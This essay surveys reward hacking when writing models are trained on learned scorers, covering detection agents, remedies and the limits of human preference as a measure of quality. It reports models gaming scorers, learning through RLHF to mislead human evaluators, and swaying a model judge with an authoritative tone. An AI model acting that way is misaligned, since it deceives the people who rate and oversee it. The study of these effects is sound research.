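Wang and colleagues also built a detection agent, a language model that searches the training log and counts patterns in it. It can read the requests, drafts, scores and rubrics, but isn't told which bias the researchers planted. The agent compares early drafts with late ones, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change occurs, and narrows down when it began.

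The agent detected hacking in all six runs, and the best version's estimates were off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. These figures cover only runs that went wrong, so they don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. In real training, someone would also have to decide whether the change the agent found was a fault or an improvement.

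### Remedies and the readers they need

Debate training is one remedy. The others below work with an ordinary scorer.

**A stronger KL penalty** can be applied without readers, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it acted much like stopping training earlier, because the true score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point. They warn that this result may depend on their settings. Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty and cut the average answer to general questions from 230 tokens to 120, but model judges then preferred the normally trained model's answers 55% of the time. When length was the only reward, removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 56% to 53%, possibly because nothing then discouraged repetitive padding. Choosing the right strength requires a measure of quality other than the reward, and readers have to provide that measure when quality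 is a matter of taste.

A **length penalty** can push a good long draft below its group's average and lift a mediocre short one above it. When Weng and colleagues applied an existing method to stored groups of drafts, it reversed the direction of training for 11.7% of them. Their own method calculates each draft's advantage from quality alone, then adds a bonus only if the advantage is positive and the draft is shorter than the average draft with a positive advantage. The bonus shrinks when the good drafts differ clearly in quality. Answers were about 32% shorter than with training on quality alone, and two models kept 102% and 98% of their average gains, compared with between 68% and 76% for two other methods.

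Penalizing length can introduce new faults. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a plain length penalty. The average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed no such loss. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

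Lamparth and colleagues also tested a published correction for length bias. Across all answers, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same request, however, the four strongest scorers now tended to give shorter ones higher scores, and three of the four had a stronger length bias than before. This matters for group-relative training, which compares answers to the same request. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. They recommend testing a correction on drafts selected or trained with the new scorer, and tracking confidence and flattery as well as length. Programs can count words and check known facts, but readers are still needed to notice new faults that nobody thought to measure.

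**Several scorers** can compensate for each other's mistakes. Suppose two scorers give Draft C, the long, self-praising explanation, 9 and 4 points. Using the lower score removes most of the benefit of fooling one of them. But if both learned from comparisons in which long texts usually won, both may give it 9. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title summarizes its finding that such ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. With rubrics, a developer can also vary the criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes *Rubric Dropout*, which leaves out a random selection of criteria at each step so that the model never trains twice on the same list. These methods don't need human readers, but only an outside check can reveal an error that all the scorers share.

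**Fresh comparisons** address the cause, since they teach the scorer about the kind of draft that the model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by dividing a run of distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds, with a new scorer for each:

$$
k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k
$$

With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.4$ and $d=8$, using one scorer throughout gives a true score of about 1.3, and replacing it halfway gives about 3.6. These figures come from a calculation rather than an experiment, and they assume that each new scorer is as good as the last and that the distances add up. Readers, or a judge more reliable than the old scorer, need to label the new drafts, because the old scorer would pass on its own errors.

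**Early stopping** is the simplest remedy, and DeepSeek relied on it when training with its preference model. It is hard to know when to stop, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are unknown in a real run and the reward doesn't show when the writing starts to get worse. Readers can compare drafts from successive saved versions of the model without knowing which is newer. A few hundred comparisons would reveal a clear decline but not a slight one. The question readers are asked also matters. GPT-4o's users rated the flattering version well, and readers asked only which reply they liked better might have approved it too.

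## Where readers' preference and quality part

When developers use readers to catch a scorer's errors, they treat the readers' choices as correct. If a scorer predicted those choices perfectly, even for drafts unlike any it had seen, a writing model could still score well by exploiting the readers' mistakes. It could also please every reader with explanations that teach little, or by writing nearly the same story for a thousand users.

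### Ordinary and expert readers

A perfect scorer would still have to predict somebody's choices, and people with literary training often choose differently from people without it.

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University asked 1,682 adults to rate short stories on comparable themes, three by people and three by ChatGPT. According to Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers’ tastes* (2026), participants rated ChatGPT's stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for engagement. The researchers also told participants whether a story was by a person or by AI, sometimes falsely, and participants gave higher ratings to stories they believed were by people.

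That second effect does not depend on the text. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (University of Michigan Alumni Association, 2026) likewise reports that people judged identical writing less authentic and less enjoyable when they thought its author had used AI. This is a good reason for the usual practice of hiding authorship from raters.

The preference for ChatGPT's stories is small and comes from only three stories on each side. One weak human story could account for much of it, and recruiting more participants would not fix that. Accounts of the study also disagree on whether each participant read one of the six stories (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East) or all six (Il Foglio). Still, Gülen (2024), in *Readers pick ChatGPT over legendary poets*, reports a similar result for poetry, where people often preferred ChatGPT's verses to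 those of poets such as Shakespeare and Plath.

In the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, general readers leaned towards the models' excerpts on quality, but readers with a creative-writing degree strongly preferred the human ones. Once a model had been trained on an author's complete works, the readers with degrees preferred its excerpts too. Evidently something in the first set of excerpts had put them off, rather than machine text as such, and general readers either missed it or didn't mind.

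A creative-writing degree teaches conventions, such as restraint and a dislike of stated morals, and someone who wants a comforting bedtime story isn't wrong to ignore them. When expert taste reflects these conventions, it is only one taste among many, and a developer should ask the intended readers which stories they prefer.

But experts have also read more. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) notes that some people who know AI text well can reliably recognise it from its structure and vocabulary, without any training. A stock phrase seems fresh to someone meeting it for the first time. We could test how much of the disagreement comes from experience by having ordinary readers compare two stories, read twenty more by the same model, and then compare the first two again. If their choices moved towards the experts', the experts had noticed something that other readers would also notice after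 reading more.

Until someone runs that test, a developer has to decide which group the scorer should follow, because a scorer trained on one group's preferences predicts the other's poorly. The scorer trained on Reddit votes did no better than guessing on the paragraphs professionals edited for Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu.

### Model judges and expert prose

Developers often use a language model as the judge instead of either group. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, researchers at Meta tested how such judges treat expert writing. They took published computer-science papers, removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol write a replacement of similar length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. They preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote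 and which judged. With a rubric generated by GPT-5.6, the replacement scored higher every time.

This doesn't prove that the judges were wrong, since plenty of published academics write badly. The rubrics are better evidence against them. Each rubric listed the paper's claims, methods and results, and a section earned credit for each one it mentioned. An introduction therefore scored well if it summarised the whole paper, and lost points if it left out details the reader didn't need yet.

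An academic describes a similar experience in Future of Being Human's *Publish or Perish*. He edited a paper that Claude Fable 5 had written in his field, line by line, and thought he had clearly improved it. Fable and the other models he asked judged his version to be far worse. The example covers only one paper, and he was judging his own edits.

Meta's remedy is to adjust the rubrics until they favour the experts.

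1. A model writes rubrics by following a set of instructions.
2. A judge uses the rubrics to score both the experts' sections and a model's replacements.
3. Another model looks at the cases where the replacement won and revises the instructions to increase the experts' lead.
4. After several rounds, the writing model trains against the resulting rubrics. The process then starts again with the improved writer.

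In a trial with sections from 13 papers, the experts went from trailing by an average of 4.2 points to leading by 2.76 on the five held-out papers. The revised criteria gave credit for choosing what to include, being concise, and keeping to the section's purpose.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B for two rounds and had GPT-5.6 score the sections it wrote with rubrics from three rounds. On this scale, the human originals score 10.

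| Writer | Round 1 rubrics | Round 2 rubrics | Round 3 rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

Ranking each writer by its lowest score puts the trained model first with 9.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 second with 9.4. But the model had trained on the first two of the three rubric sets, and on the third it only ties with Opus 5.5. Its improvement over its starting point, from 8.4 to 9.6, is more convincing. Such rubrics can also transfer poorly to other writers. For example, the second set placed eight of the ten models tested above the experts.

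In a small blind test on sections of their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained model's version to the untrained model's by 16 to 2. For story continuations, the result was 19 to 1. Chance would very rarely produce such lopsided results, but the researchers had designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. They also compared the trained model only with its untrained version, so the test doesn't show how close it came to the human originals. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports a much weaker result for Wikipedia articles. Training raised the model's score only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9.

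The method also assumes that the expert's text is always better, which is reasonable while the model writes worse than the experts. If the model began to write better than they do, the procedure would still search for criteria that favour the experts' texts, and might start to penalise the model for what it does well.

### Answers that convince without being right

A reader who picks Draft B, which explains the Moon's phases vividly but wrongly as the Earth's shadow, is going against their own standard. They wanted to know what causes the phases, and would probably change their mind if they learned that the shadow doesn't.

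Training can make such choices more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models on a reward learned from human preferences, then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The models became more convincing but no more accurate, though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on questions about long texts and 18 points more often on programming problems.

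Those models are old, but the conditions for the problem remain. In 2026, Google DeepMind's solver learned to sway a model judge with an authoritative tone. In that year's persuasion experiments, people could hardly tell when more of an AI system's claims were false.

There is also evidence that an AI text can persuade people more than its source does. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment in which people said they would buy a product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive AI summary of its reviews, and 52.3% after reading the reviews. The researchers attribute the difference to changes in framing, though a summary is also shorter and easier to read.

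A false explanation may be especially hard to undo if it is a story. In the online experiments reported in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false figures changed people's beliefs little or not at all, while false stories left a substantial effect. The experiments didn't cover science lessons, but a child might well remember the shadow sliding over the Moon like a curtain long after a teacher has explained why it is wrong.

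Suppose Draft B beats the plain, correct Draft A in 80% of comparisons when the reader doesn't notice the error, and in 5% when the reader does. If a share $d$ of readers notice, Draft B's win rate is

$$
0.8(1-d)+0.05d=0.8-0.75d
$$

Draft B loses most comparisons only if more than 40% of readers notice its error. If 30% notice, it wins 57.5% of comparisons. A scorer that perfectly predicts readers' preferences will predict that rate, so training on its scores favours the wrong explanation. Taking a majority vote among more readers of the same kind would make Draft B win even more often.

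To avoid defining quality by what misinformed people choose, a developer can give readers sources, more time or a critic's objections, and count only the choices they make afterwards. This would deal with much of the problem for short explanations. It takes more work for long or technical ones, where checking a claim may take longer than reading the draft.

### Liking an explanation and learning from it

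An explanation can be correct and pleasant to read and still leave the reader unable to use it.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had 126 people answer 300 multi-step questions with the help of plans written by language models, and also asked which plans people preferred. Neither people's preferences nor those of preference models reliably predicted which plans helped. People were about as successful with plans they liked as with plans they didn't. They tended to like plans that were short and resembled the question. In an earlier study by the same group, 45 students used memory aids to learn vocabulary, and the aids they rated highly were not always the ones that helped them learn.

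Plans and memory aids differ from scientific explanations, but we could test the two drafts about the Moon in a similar way. We could give Draft A to some twelve-year-olds and Draft B to others, and ask how much they enjoyed it. A week later, we could ask them a question that neither draft answers directly: if there is a half Moon in the afternoon sky, where is the Sun?

Draft B's readers would look for a shadow and go wrong. Draft A's readers could also struggle, because they may be able to repeat its explanation without being able to picture it. A third draft might ask readers to hold a ball at arm's length near a lamp and turn around slowly. That is more work than reading, and some children would like it less, but it could well teach them the most.

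Recent models' prose shows signs of having become harder to follow. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) counted constructions that earlier experiments had linked to reading difficulty. These include strings of three or more nouns, relative clauses without "that", and verbs for living things used with inanimate subjects, as in a conversation that is "eating its own tail". They compared language models' conversations, coding sessions and essays with roughly similar human writing. All nine models at or near the frontier used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word combinations than people did.

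The researchers tested whether the models' writing was difficult simply because they had more complicated things to say. They had a program translate each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The difficult features mostly became less common, so easier wording had been available. Translation tends to make any text plainer, but the older Llama models' text changed much less, which suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the result.

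The researchers suspect that training on checkable answers is responsible, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not anyone can follow it, while limits on length favour dense wording. They tested part of this idea by training a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Each event had a shorter and a longer correct wording, for instance without and with an optional "that". With a length penalty and no KL penalty, the model dropped "that" more than 98% of the time, and the tendency extended to constructions it had not trained on. People tend to keep "that" when the words after it are less predictable. Penalising length to stop a model from padding its answers may therefore make its sentences harder to read as well as shorter.

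Clark and colleagues did not test whether readers understood less. The trend is also not inevitable, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 on 19 of their 21 comparisons of difficult features. Human preferences may even help reverse it, because readers can often tell when a sentence is tiresome. They are worse at telling whether they have understood an explanation that reads smoothly.

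A developer could base part of the reward on how well readers answer a question after reading the text. The question should require them to apply what they read. The writing model should not be given the question in advance, or it could learn to put the answer in the text without explaining anything.

### One good story and a thousand similar ones

Comparisons record how much readers like one text next to another, but not what else the model has written. If a thousand people ask for a ghost story and each gets a good one about a lighthouse keeper, all thousand may be satisfied, and no comparison will show that the stories lack variety.

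Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this sameness to the readers. They found that people tend to favour the more typical of two answers even when both are equally correct, and they call this typicality bias. If $r_{\text{true}}$ is a draft's quality, the score that predicts readers' choices is then

$$
r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\log\pi_0(y\mid x)
$$

where $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model would write draft $y$ for request $x$, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula for the best writing model under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

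$$
\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}
$$

With the bias, training raises the probabilities of equally good drafts to a power greater than 1, which favours drafts that were already common. Without it, these drafts would keep their original proportions. For example, a ghost story might have four equally good settings. With the invented values $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the power is 6.

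| Setting | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 40% | 84% |
| Empty house | 30% | 15% |
| Night ferry | 20% | 1.3% |
| Swimming pool | 10% | 0.02% |

A perfect scorer would not prevent this, because it predicts the choices of readers who are themselves biased. Variety can also shrink without any typicality bias. If readers on average like one setting slightly more, by 0.2 on the score, training with the same KL penalty can make that setting about seven times as common relative to the others.

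Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that the sameness extends across models from different developers. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Switching to another company's model would therefore not have helped much.

Some of this similarity is harmless. A thousand children who ask about the Moon need the same facts, and each reads only one explanation. Similarity matters more to a novelist who asks for ten ideas and gets ten versions of the same one, or to a teacher who receives thirty similar stories. It also affects people who don't use models, if the stories they come across become more alike.

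One remedy, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, is to ask the model for several answers at once, with a probability for each. A model asked for one story tends to write the typical one, about the lighthouse, but a typical list contains different stories. In creative writing, this method made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as those the model gave when asked directly.

Another puts variety into the reward. Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, train a model to play characters. For each draft $i$ in a group, they calculate

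$$
s_i=R_i^{\text{pair}}+\lambda R_i^{\text{div}}
$$

The first part comes from comparisons. The program splits the group into random pairs, and a judge reads each pair in both orders. If the winner changes with the order, neither draft counts in that training step. Otherwise the loser gets $-\gamma$ and the winner gets $\gamma$, reduced if the winner is longer than the shortest winner in the group. Here $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number.

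For the second part, another model turns each draft into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program measures the distance $d_i$ between a draft and the average of its subgroup, then rescales it:

$$
R_i^{\text{div}}=\frac{d_i-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}
$$

The most unusual draft gets a score of 1 and the most typical gets 0. The constant $\lambda$ sets the weight of this score. If the winners are equally short, an unusual loser can outscore a typical winner only when $\lambda$ is more than twice $\gamma$, so a modest $\lambda$ rewards variety mainly among drafts that the judge already prefers.

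Cao and colleagues report that, with models of at most 3 billion parameters, drafts from their method fell into 30% more clusters of meaning on average than drafts from ordinary group-relative training. They set the variety reward to zero when the drafts in a subgroup are nearly the same distance from its average. This avoids magnifying trivial differences, but a model that has started to write nearly identical drafts gets no reward for moving away from them.

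A reward for unusual meaning suits ghost stories much better than explanations. If seven drafts correctly explain the Moon's phases and one gives the cause as the Earth's shadow, the wrong draft may differ most from the average and receive the full bonus. Here too, the facts need a separate check first. Two stories can also be far apart in meaning, one set on a ferry and the other in a swimming pool, but still share a twist and a closing sentence.

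### Whether readers can be wrong about quality

One objection to all these cases is that "quality" just means what better-informed readers would prefer. Philosophers have long argued about this.

David Hume gave a classic version of the preference view in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). For him, the standard is the joint verdict of good critics, who have practice, a sharp eye for detail, experience of comparing works, and no prejudice. Applied to writing models, this view implies that the problems above arise because readers lack information. The reader who chose Draft B lacked a fact, and the reader who was charmed by the lighthouse had not seen the other 999 stories. On this view, whichever text readers prefer when they have all the relevant information and enough time is the better one.

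It is hard to identify good critics without just picking those who agree with us. Hume borrows a story from *Don Quixote* to show how it can sometimes be done. Two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron. People laugh at both until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather strap. A developer can use the same test to find the raters who notice most, by preferring those whose remarks other readers can confirm once they know where to look. The developer still has to decide how much each remark should count.

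Realists hold that a text has merits and faults whatever anyone prefers, and that even careful readers can miss them. *Moby-Dick* got mixed reviews and sold poorly in 1851, and became a classic only in the twentieth century. A realist will say the book was just as good in 1851. A defender of the preference view can agree, and say that its first readers were not yet well enough prepared for it. They still disagree about why the later readers were right. The realist thinks those readers discovered what was good about the book, while the defender of the preference view thinks that being valued by such readers is what makes it good.

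The realist view is strongest for explanations, because whether an explanation helps a child work out where the Sun is doesn't depend on what anyone likes. It is harder to apply to stories, because if no reader, however patient or experienced, would ever notice a supposed merit, a developer has nothing to train on, and a critic who insists it exists may only be defending a personal taste.

The two views lead to different choices of people to ask.

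| What the model writes | If quality is informed preference | If readers can miss quality |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the Moon's phases | Children and teachers who know the right cause and have seen how much each draft taught | Children who answer questions afterwards, and an astronomer who checks the facts |
| One ghost story | Experienced readers of ghost stories, with plenty of time and no information about the author | The same readers again after some months, and critics who must point to passages |
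| A thousand ghost stories | Readers who have seen a large sample of them | The same readers, with a separate measure of how much the stories repeat each other |

On either view, a hurried rater's choice is only weak evidence. The two views differ in practice when well-informed readers agree with each other but some other test contradicts them. Suppose experienced teachers who know the right cause all prefer Draft A, but children learn more from the ball and the lamp. A realist would overrule the teachers, while a defender of the preference view would show them the children's answers and ask again. Most would presumably change their minds. For a ghost story, there may be no such result to show readers. If experienced readers still preferred the lighthouse after reading the other 999 stories, the preference view would give a developer no reason to train for anything else.
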